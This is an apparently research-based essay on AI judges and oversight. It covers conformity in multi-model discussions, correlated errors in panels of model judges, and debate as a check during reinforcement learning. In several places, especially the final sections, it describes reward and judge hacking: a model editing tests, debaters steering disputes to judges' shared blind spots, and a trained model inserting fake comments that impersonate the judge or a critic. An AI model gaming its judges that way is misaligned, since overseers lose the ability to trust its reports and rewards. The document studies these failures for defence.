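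Discussion can look very effective when a study doesn't compare it with models reconsidering alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested small models in teams of ten identical copies over three rounds. On hard arithmetic problems, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 25.6% of the time, and a team that discussed its answers was right 58.8% of the time. But a team whose members revised their answers alone reached 61.0%, and a team whose members read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 63.2%.

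*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports one of the most favourable results for discussion. Teams of models had to work out each character's role from what the characters said, in puzzles where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. On puzzles with four characters, the share of models with a fully correct solution rose from 35% before discussion to 77% after it. The researchers varied team size, the order in which teams discussed the characters and several other features, but they did not test models that worked through the puzzle again alone, so some of the gain may have come from models reconsidering their answers rather than from discussion.

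### Switching for reasons or for numbers

Hao and colleagues also looked at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when a copy reconsidered alone. In 29.3% of these cases, the copy switched to another copy's answer after seeing only the other copies' answers, so no argument can have caused the switch. The researchers call this strict conformity. That term may be too strong, because a copy has some reason to doubt itself when four others disagree with it, and some copies may have switched by chance. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical requests in 22.4% of comparisons.

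Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers changed only when the copy could read the others' reasoning. Of those, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. A smaller share of these switches corrected a mistake than of those made on bare answers, although reasons ought to produce better switches.

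False arguments, like true ones, can persuade. A follow-up experiment used 500 cases that the researchers had picked because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. In each case, a single peer backed a wrong answer. All three models tested adopted the wrong answer more often when the peer added a plausible argument than when it merely stated the answer: 87% versus 64% for GPT-4o, 37% versus 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 54% versus 23% for Qwen3-Plus. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

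There is also evidence that models influence each other for the better. About half of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when alone had no correct peer to learn from. When at least one peer was right, copies moved from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers shared the copy's first answer, the rates were 33% and 24% when copies saw only answers, and 40% and 32% when they also saw reasoning.

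The number of correct peers still mattered a great deal. The researchers built groups in which none, one, two or three of a copy's four peers had the right answer. The copy was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Stronger models that begin in a wrong majority recover more often than weaker ones, but most of the time they still end up wrong. In the puzzle experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recovered in only 3.6% of these cases, compared with 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% for GPT-5 mini. Models that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Escapes from a wrong majority were uncommon, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they were the most strongly associated with a correct solution. Teams with no clear majority at the start also did better, other things being equal.

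### Stated answers and internal states

A model's statements in a group can differ from its private answers. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of 20 models discussed a norm that 16 of them had instructions to oppose privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% conformed in public. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) found that ambiguous comments from peers could lead models to agree publicly on a decision that most of them had not chosen in private. Models can also agree in private but not in public. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), one participant kept repeating a falsehood. Other models adopted it in their private answers but rarely endorsed it in the discussion, so a judge who read only the discussion would miss the spread of the error.

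A private answer is still only another statement, so *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the models' internal activity. It used questions with a hidden middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Nobody in the exchange mentioned Spain, so if the model's internal activity still pointed to Spain while it answered "Rome", it was still working out a step towards the answer it had given up. Models rarely switched to the wrong answer on questions about capitals, and most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities.

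The researchers read the activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model is poised to produce. They measured how often the middle step ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name.

| Model | Switched with its earlier answer visible | Switched with that answer hidden | Middle step still detected after a switch, answer visible | Middle step still detected after a switch, answer hidden |
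|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

In many cases, then, a model that had joined the majority was still computing the premise of its original answer. In the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened the premise's trace, the original answer again became the most likely in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated name. Doing the same in Gemma or Llama had no effect.

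Ni and Zou don't conclude that these models secretly believed their first answer. A weak trace doesn't show that a model changed its mind either, because the trace largely disappeared when a coordinator ordered models to give a certain answer whatever they thought. The method also doesn't give a judge a better way to count votes. In the first round of free discussion among three copies of a model, votes based on internal activity were slightly less accurate than votes based on stated answers in all four models tested.

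Hiding the earlier answer made three of these four models more likely to follow a wrong majority, and Qwen3.5-4B went from rarely switching to nearly always switching. But an AI judge that can see its first answer may keep it even when it is wrong. A supervisor should therefore test both arrangements on questions with known answers before deciding how much weight to give a model's agreement.

### Right answers that disappear

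A group can fail to choose the right answer even when one of its members has found it. For each team, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared how often at least one of the ten copies gave the right answer with how often the team's vote was right. The gap ranged from 5.7 to 32.3 percentage points. It was largest for Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic, where at least one copy was right on 53.0% of the problems but the team's vote was right on 20.7%. Teams of the same model were right 48.3% of the time when their members revised their answers alone.

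The researchers attribute the gaps mainly to copies following the most common answer, and say that how often copies did so was the strongest predictor of the gap. Their figures don't support this, because the largest gap occurred where copies did so least, 26.5% of the time. Ministral's copies abandoned right answers in 70% of cases after reading their peers' reasoning, but they ended up agreeing less than copies that revised alone. That reasoning seems to have confused them rather than persuaded them. Some gap is also unavoidable, because any vote discards a right answer that only one or two copies hold, and on four-option questions some of those answers are lucky guesses.

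Conformity does more harm to later checks. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), nearly all disagreement vanished within one round of discussion, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one participant's vote with a verifier's corrected some errors before the discussion, when one vote could still tip a divided panel. It corrected none afterwards, because the panels that were wrong were united.

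### When dissent goes unstated

Some experiments find large gains from discussion, though it would only do harm if conformity were its only effect. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, try to explain the difference with a simple model of a group in which nearly everyone is wrong.

Suppose participants who disagree with the majority state its answer instead of their own a fraction *c* of the time, and each time they do, they come to believe it with probability *a*. Let γ be the net rate at which seeing open dissent moves participants towards the right answer. In each round, the size of the small group that holds the right answer is multiplied by 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ, so the group grows only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). If γ is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the right answer can spread as long as participants withhold dissent less than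 60% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 33%.

The researchers tested this on nine language models with a hiring task. All five participants read a briefing that listed three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Most participants also held two private points for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so each of them saw four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. If five such participants pooled all their points, they would have eleven for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker. In each round, participants made a public recommendation and could disclose one private point. The researchers also asked them separately for an answer that nobody else would see.

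Groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above the limit. The pattern also appeared on two of three other sets of problems and was unclear on the third. Asking participants to be honest even when everyone else disagreed reduced withholding, and asking them to value agreement increased it. When the researchers replaced the public answers with the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. Using the private answers instead raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini, the one model of the four tested whose public and private answers had differed much.

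Telling models to speak up is therefore not always enough. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but they more often adopted the majority's answer in private too. They also tended to disclose the evidence that supported their own choice. When the researchers turned this reasoning off or down, the group gained more from discussion in all six models they tested this way.

The formula is better at ranking groups than at predicting how often they recover. Groups that began with a wrong majority recovered more often than it predicted, because participants disclosed facts, which the formula doesn't account for. The measure of withholding is also too broad to separate withholding from persuasion, since a participant that changed its mind because of new evidence counts as having withheld its earlier view. Even so, the experiment with replaced answers is good evidence that open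 dissent causes some of the gain, at least when participants hold different facts.

### Overruling the majority

When a group remains split, the judge can side with the minority, but needs a way to tell when it should. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, about a quarter.

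The researchers trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, to spot those cases. It uses 22 features of the discussion, including how often participants endorsed each side's reasoning, who changed position and whether the lone model kept its answer. GPT-4o produces eight of the features by rating the quality of the arguments.

| Method | Majority answers rightly overruled | Majority answers wrongly overruled | Change in overall accuracy |
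|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the discussion and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| Perfect choice between the two sides | 175 | 0 | +9.98 points |

He and colleagues think GPT-4o failed because it shares the participants' blind spots. It may also have overruled the majority too readily. The classifier overruled the majority only when its confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each collection of questions to get the largest gain. GPT-4o had no such adjustment. With a single threshold for all the questions, the classifier's best gain was 1.08 points. On arithmetic, the classifier overruled the majority 11 times and was right every time, but on common-sense questions it found only 3 of the 54 cases in which the minority was right. The method seems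 most useful when a lone dissenter can point to a definite error.

Simply making models more independent does not work as well. Hao and colleagues identified the copies most likely to change their answers under peer influence and told them to think independently. This prevented switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When they used the known answers to pick out copies that were right and at high risk of being misled, the same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. A supervisor doesn't have those answers and so needs an independent check, such as running a program or looking up a source.

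A judge can refuse to accept an answer even when the debaters are unanimous. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models discuss exam questions over four rounds and state a probability for every option. Their method averages these probabilities and uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off. If only one option passes the cut-off, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person decides. The method referred 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers to a person, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones.

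A simpler rule, which accepts an answer only if its average probability is at least 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. Under that rule, the error rate among accepted unanimous answers would fall from about 15% to 5%, and people would have to review about a third of all unanimous answers. The amount of human review depends on the subject. In law, Wang and colleagues' method left 94% of the questions to people.

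### Early and late agreement

In the same experiment, a unanimous answer was more likely to be right if the three models had agreed from the start. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those discussions (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. They agreed from the start on the other 2,195 questions, and 117 of those discussions (about 5%) ended that way. A judge who knew nothing else could put the odds that a unanimous answer is right at about 18 to 1 if the models had agreed from the start, but only about 3 to 1 if they had come to agree later.

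These figures don't show that discussion caused the errors, because hard questions produce both disagreement and mistakes. But a judge often can't tell which questions are hard for the models, and a judge who sees only the final answers misses the warning that early disagreement gives.

The judge, or whoever runs the discussion, can keep that information with a few steps.

1. Collect each model's answer, probability and main reason before it sees anyone else's.
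2. Have each model reconsider once alone, and record any change. Later changes are then less likely to be second thoughts.
3. Let the models exchange reasons and evidence, and ask them to state disagreement openly. Record every change, when it happened and which claim the model gives as its reason.
4. Check that claim directly. A model's explanation may not describe what made it switch, but the claim can still be true and relevant.
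5. Count the checked claim as evidence once, however many models it convinced. If nobody can name a claim that holds up, go back to the answers from before the exchange.

In the discussion about Frontier, the two models that switched might cite a published speed test. The judge can look up the test, and if it shows a billion billion calculations per second, that result settles the question regardless of the vote. If the two models cite only the other models' agreement, the judge should still treat the vote as three to two.

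## Combining the verdicts of several judges

If one judge is right only 70% of the time, a supervisor can ask several judges and take the majority's answer. The mathematical case for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent. Then a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows.

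With three such judges, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges the figure is 90%, and with 25 it is 98%. By the same theorem, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, so a debater who can push every judge's accuracy below 50% benefits from a bigger panel.

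Independence is the premise that usually fails. Judges of one debate read the same transcript and often reason in similar ways. The rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested moved readers towards whichever side used them, so a panel of those readers would tend to shift towards the same side.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians measure shared error with a correlation, written φ, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. Two judges who are each wrong on 30% of questions will both be wrong on 9% if their errors are unrelated, and on about 17% if φ is 0.39.

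For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. The share of a panel that errs varies from question to question, and if the judges are independent, this variance is inversely proportional to the size of the panel. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The formula gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance, which is k when φ is 0 and one when φ is 1.

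In the earlier example, the ten readers of one transcript could never be more than 80% accurate together. Their φ is about 0.34, so their ten votes are worth about two and a half independent votes, even though none of them copied another.

### Nine models, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the label chosen by most of the 100 people who labelled that pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes.

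Adding judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Doubling the panel to 18 judges would make it worth 2.35 votes, whereas halving the correlation would make the original nine judges worth 3.5 votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

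All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Independent judges of this ability would have been wrong on about one in 5,000 of their unanimous answers, but these models were wrong on one in eleven. Their agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the models disagreed. On 51 pairs no model had the right answer, so no way of counting the votes could have found it.

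Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, which would exaggerate the correlation. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a request, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

The panel did worse than its best member in the other tests. On a second collection of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. On the choice between responses, the best member scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%. A supervisor needs questions with known answers to identify the best judge, and picking the top scorer after the test somewhat overstates its accuracy. But anyone who has such questions should compare the panel with its best member before paying for nine verdicts.

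Kohli also tried more complex ways of combining the votes. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised the main score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Inferring each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%, because judges who share mistakes agree with each other and so can be rated as reliable. Across four tests, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap in one test but did worse than a plain majority vote in another.

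### Where independence might come from

Using models from different developers helped little, because their errors had a correlation of about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

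Adding a judge of a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that writes no text and only returns a probability for each permitted answer. On the questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%. The researchers had expected the two kinds of judge to err in different places. Part of this overlap may come from the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, and every model would then miss those conventions in the same way.

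Asking one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), repeated verdicts from a Qwen3 model on difficult comparisons had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. For MiniMax models, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, five votes were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. A calculation that allowed for correlation predicted the accuracy of the combined verdicts to within two percentage points, while one that assumed independence was typically off by eight or nine.

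Yang and colleagues conclude that a jury's size matters less than how strongly its members' errors are correlated. They illustrate this with the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The example is odd because the model was worse than chance, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The calculation that allows for correlated errors closely matched the results of all the juries, which is better evidence for the conclusion. Juries made up of different models also fell short of what independent judges would achieve.

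People may be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. But Kohli drew these labels at random from the 100 given for each pair and checked them against the majority of the same 100. This comparison can't detect mistakes shared by most people, which are the ones that matter most, because it would count them as right answers.

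### Voting and discussion after a debate

The models in these experiments judged short texts, not debates. Carro and colleagues tested panels on the debates about science and technology described earlier, with both people and AI models as judges. In the table, the rows for votes and for panels that had to agree show how often the panel was right, and the other rows show how often its members were right individually.

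| Judges | Arrangement | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| People | Vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People | Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People | Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority vote of three | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
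| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Vote of three weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Three who had to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Seven, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Judges drawn from five AI models | Seven, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The members of each human voting panel never met, because the researchers formed the 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately. In the weighted vote, each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence after the debate, so one person at 90 would outweigh two at 40. Accuracy rose significantly for both kinds of vote, and the weighted vote reached the highest accuracy of any human arrangement.

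Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the panel members, about 59% of individuals were right after reading the debate. A majority vote of three independent people with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, and the panels were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence then raised the number of correct panels by two, out of 72, which could easily be luck.

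A panel's accuracy depended much more on its members' initial beliefs than on how it counted votes. With the weighted vote, panels were right 86% of the time after the debate if most members began with a true general belief about the topic, and 44% of the time if most began with a false one. Debate raised the accuracy of the second group from 19%, but it remained below the 50% expected from random guessing.

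In the discussion experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator to encourage everyone to speak. Eighty were right before the discussion and 79 were right after it, because six moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71. People who heard a lone adviser also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

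The researchers gave each judge on the AI panels a true or false belief about the topic, with one belief held by one more judge than the other. Neither kind of vote improved significantly after the debate, and going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Weighting by confidence is also riskier with these judges, because those with a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, so their wrong answers counted for more.

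Requiring three copies of Claude to agree significantly lowered their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels with a mostly true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, while panels with a mostly false belief barely changed. However, the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and the overall drop was only 19 panels, so deadlock may account for much of it. For a supervisor, a deadlock does less harm than a wrong verdict because it shows that someone else needs to look at the question.

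The changes of mind are clearer evidence of conformity. When panels of three copies were free to disagree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When they had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges did not keep correct answers more often than wrong ones. In free discussion, those with a true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false belief gave up a wrong one 17.7% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

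Discussion significantly raised the accuracy of the diverse panels, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each of these panels had seven judges drawn from five models. A minority judge with a false belief switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while one with a true belief abandoned it only 11.1% of the time. This fits the idea that discussion is useful when judges differ from one another. But the researchers also gave these judges varied personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the backgrounds. They also didn't test a simple vote by the diverse panels, which might have done as well as discussion.

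### Whether a diverse jury can stop judge hacking

A panel's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists judge hacking, because the debater looks for the questions the judges get wrong. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that juries with diverse members could reduce this risk.

The earlier example of a list of 1,024 numbers shows why they might be right. Suppose a judge consistently misreads 50 of the entries. Alice can use any one of them to hide a false total. If three judges each misread their own random set of 50, a majority will misread only about seven entries. The panel's error rate falls from 5% to 0.7%, but Alice still needs only one of those seven. With seven judges, the chance that a majority misreads even one entry is about one in six. A large enough jury can therefore protect against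 a debater who searches for the worst case.

All of this depends on the judges having different weaknesses. If every judge misreads the 307th entry in the same way, Alice can steer the dispute to that entry each time, and adding judges won't help. Kohli's nine models all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. A debater who could steer the dispute to questions like those would win every judge's vote.

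The experiments by Carro and colleagues support the argument in part. As Voudouris and colleagues had predicted, larger panels of one model did not correct an error that most of the panel shared. Diverse panels gained from discussion. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for a claim that would fool the whole panel. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial, and no experiment described here has tested a diverse panel against it.

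If a debater might have found such a claim, unanimity becomes ambiguous. Standard jury theory treats each additional vote for conviction as evidence of guilt. *When Consensus Acquits*, a study of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, examines a rule under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. It argues that the logic of this rule applies wherever a group judges together and someone could capture the group.

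Suppose nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that somebody has captured the whole panel. A captured panel votes unanimously for an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. A vote of eight to one can only come from an uncaptured panel, and it favours the majority's answer by about 377 to 1. A vote of nine to nothing favours it by only about 2.5 to 1. The gap is this large because the example assumes that capture always works on every judge. Kohli's panel was more accurate when it was unanimous, so there is no general reason to distrust agreement among AI judges. But if unanimous verdicts become more common while a debater is learning to win them, the supervisor should check some of them by another method.

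Supervisors can also try to make the judges' errors less alike. Liu and colleagues found that readers chose the side using a rhetorical device 67% of the time when that side spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. If the debaters write simultaneously, half the panel can read one side first and half the other, so that reading order favors a different side in each half. Liu and colleagues note that checklists have reduced variation between courtroom judges, but consistency alone is a poor goal, because judges who share an incomplete checklist may all miss the same important point.

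### Giving way and holding out

Courts have long experience with groups that have to agree. American trial judges commonly tell jurors to listen to one another and to change their minds if the discussion convinces them. They also tell jurors not to give up an honest conviction merely because others disagree or because they want to reach a verdict.

If the jury then reports that it cannot agree, the judge may send it back with a further instruction. In *Allen v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld an instruction that asked a juror who disagreed with a large majority for conviction to consider whether a doubt was reasonable if it had made no impression on so many equally honest and intelligent people. Lawyers sometimes call this the dynamite charge, because it is meant to break a deadlock. Some American states have rejected it in favour of milder wording that doesn't single out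 the minority.

The judge's instruction gives the jurors no new information about the case, so a juror who switches because of it adds no evidence for the verdict. The instruction is partly reasonable, because a juror whom many others contradict has probably missed something. But that was already true on the first ballot, and some of the majority may have conformed since then.

Requiring Claude's copies to agree had a similar effect. It roughly doubled the rate at which minority judges gave way and made majority judges slightly less willing to change their minds. Telling AI judges to hold their ground is only a partial remedy, because in the exam experiment described earlier it prevented good changes of mind as well as bad ones. The instruction to jurors is better because it calls for a reason, but it may help a supervisor mainly by letting judges remain in the minority, since a recorded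 dissent is a sign that the question was hard.

### Verdicts first, discussion second

Each judge should therefore record a verdict, a probability and the claim that decided the verdict before seeing anyone else's answer. Beforehand, the supervisor should give the panel questions with known answers, calculate φ, and list the questions that most of the judges got wrong. If the panel is worth only two independent votes, the supervisor can save money by dismissing most of the judges. If one judge reliably beats the majority, that judge's verdict should carry more weight.

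A simple majority vote is a sensible default. Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if the same test shows that confident judges are right more often. That was true of the people who read Carro and colleagues' debates but not of the AI judges with false beliefs.

If the judges are copies of one model, the supervisor should usually stop there, since discussion did not improve such panels' verdicts and sometimes made them worse. If the panel is diverse and divided, the judges can exchange reasons and vote again, without having to agree. Human judges can discuss the debate too, but becoming more confident afterwards is not evidence that they have become more accurate.

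The supervisor should record both votes, because the first one stands if the judges who switched can't name a claim that holds up. The record should also include any remaining dissent, which may describe an error the other judges share.

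## Using a judge's verdicts to train AI systems

Developers usually train a model on a judge's verdicts through reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and the judge gives each answer a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model produces answers that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

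Even a rare kind of wrong answer can become the most common kind of answer if the judge accepts it more often than right answers. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers, 95% of wrong answers that include the sentence "An independent check confirmed this result," and 20% of other wrong answers. At first, 60% of the model's answers are right, and 1% are wrong and include that sentence. As a simplification, suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

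| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers with the sentence | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 57% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 80% |
| 20 | 66% | 34% | 85% |
| 40 | 6% | 94% | 94% |

A developer who tested the judge on 100 answers before training would expect to see the fatal sentence once. The reward rises throughout training, so a developer who watched only the reward would think nothing was wrong.

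Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can edit the tests. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a flaw in a judge.

The judge's other regular error, rejecting a fifth of all right answers, only slows learning. The sentence takes over because the judge accepts it 95% of the time, compared with 80% for right answers. A critic therefore doesn't have to expose the sentence every time. If criticism lowered its acceptance rate to 70%, right answers would prevail in the long run.

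### Training debaters to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) provided the first clear evidence that training debaters could help a judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on verdicts from earlier debates. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

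The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training lone advisers to persuade the judge didn't improve its accuracy. The debaters had learned to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while the advisers mostly repeated themselves. The advisers' methods also carried over less well to a different judge, GPT-4o, which suggests the advisers had partly learned the first judge's quirks.

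Rebuttal seems to have mattered little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches by two opposing advisers who never saw each other's. The experiment can't show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers, because the researchers assigned the sides and made the model defend a wrong answer half the time.

### A stronger model and a frozen judge

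In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper on an experiment in which the model chose its own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

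In the comparison runs, the model played only Alice, who wrote a solution for the judge to accept or reject. In the debate runs, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward, r, was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards are called constant-sum because they always total 1.

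The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one run that trained the model directly on verified answers. That run gave an approximate upper limit on how well the others could perform.

They tracked the quality of the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

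(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 right solutions and 23 wrong ones, the average reward (the share of solutions accepted) rises from 80% to 97%, and the share of correct verdicts falls only from 85% to 76%. The coefficient drops to 0.17 because the judge now barely distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

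This is roughly what happened without a critic. The reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. She had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

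With a critic, the judge's coefficient held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. She still took mathematical shortcuts but no longer impersonated anyone. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with verified answers. Debate therefore closed roughly two percentage points, or about 45%, of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with verified answers.

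Two points is a modest gain, but the lasting accuracy matters more. The researchers found each peak by checking against the right answers. A developer who needs debate doesn't have those answers, so they can't tell when to stop training.

The comparison is imperfect because debate training was also slower. To keep it stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of the training examples taught Alice to write solutions. The slower training may partly explain why Alice took longer to exploit the judge, so the change in Alice's behaviour is better evidence than the delay that the critic made a difference.

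The experiment also helps explain why judge hacking spreads easily. When the DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice exploited the judge sooner. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem will work on most others, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a few exploitable questions could spoil a model's answers to all the rest.

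### A weaker judge and a wordier critic

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with one critique, and most slowly when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

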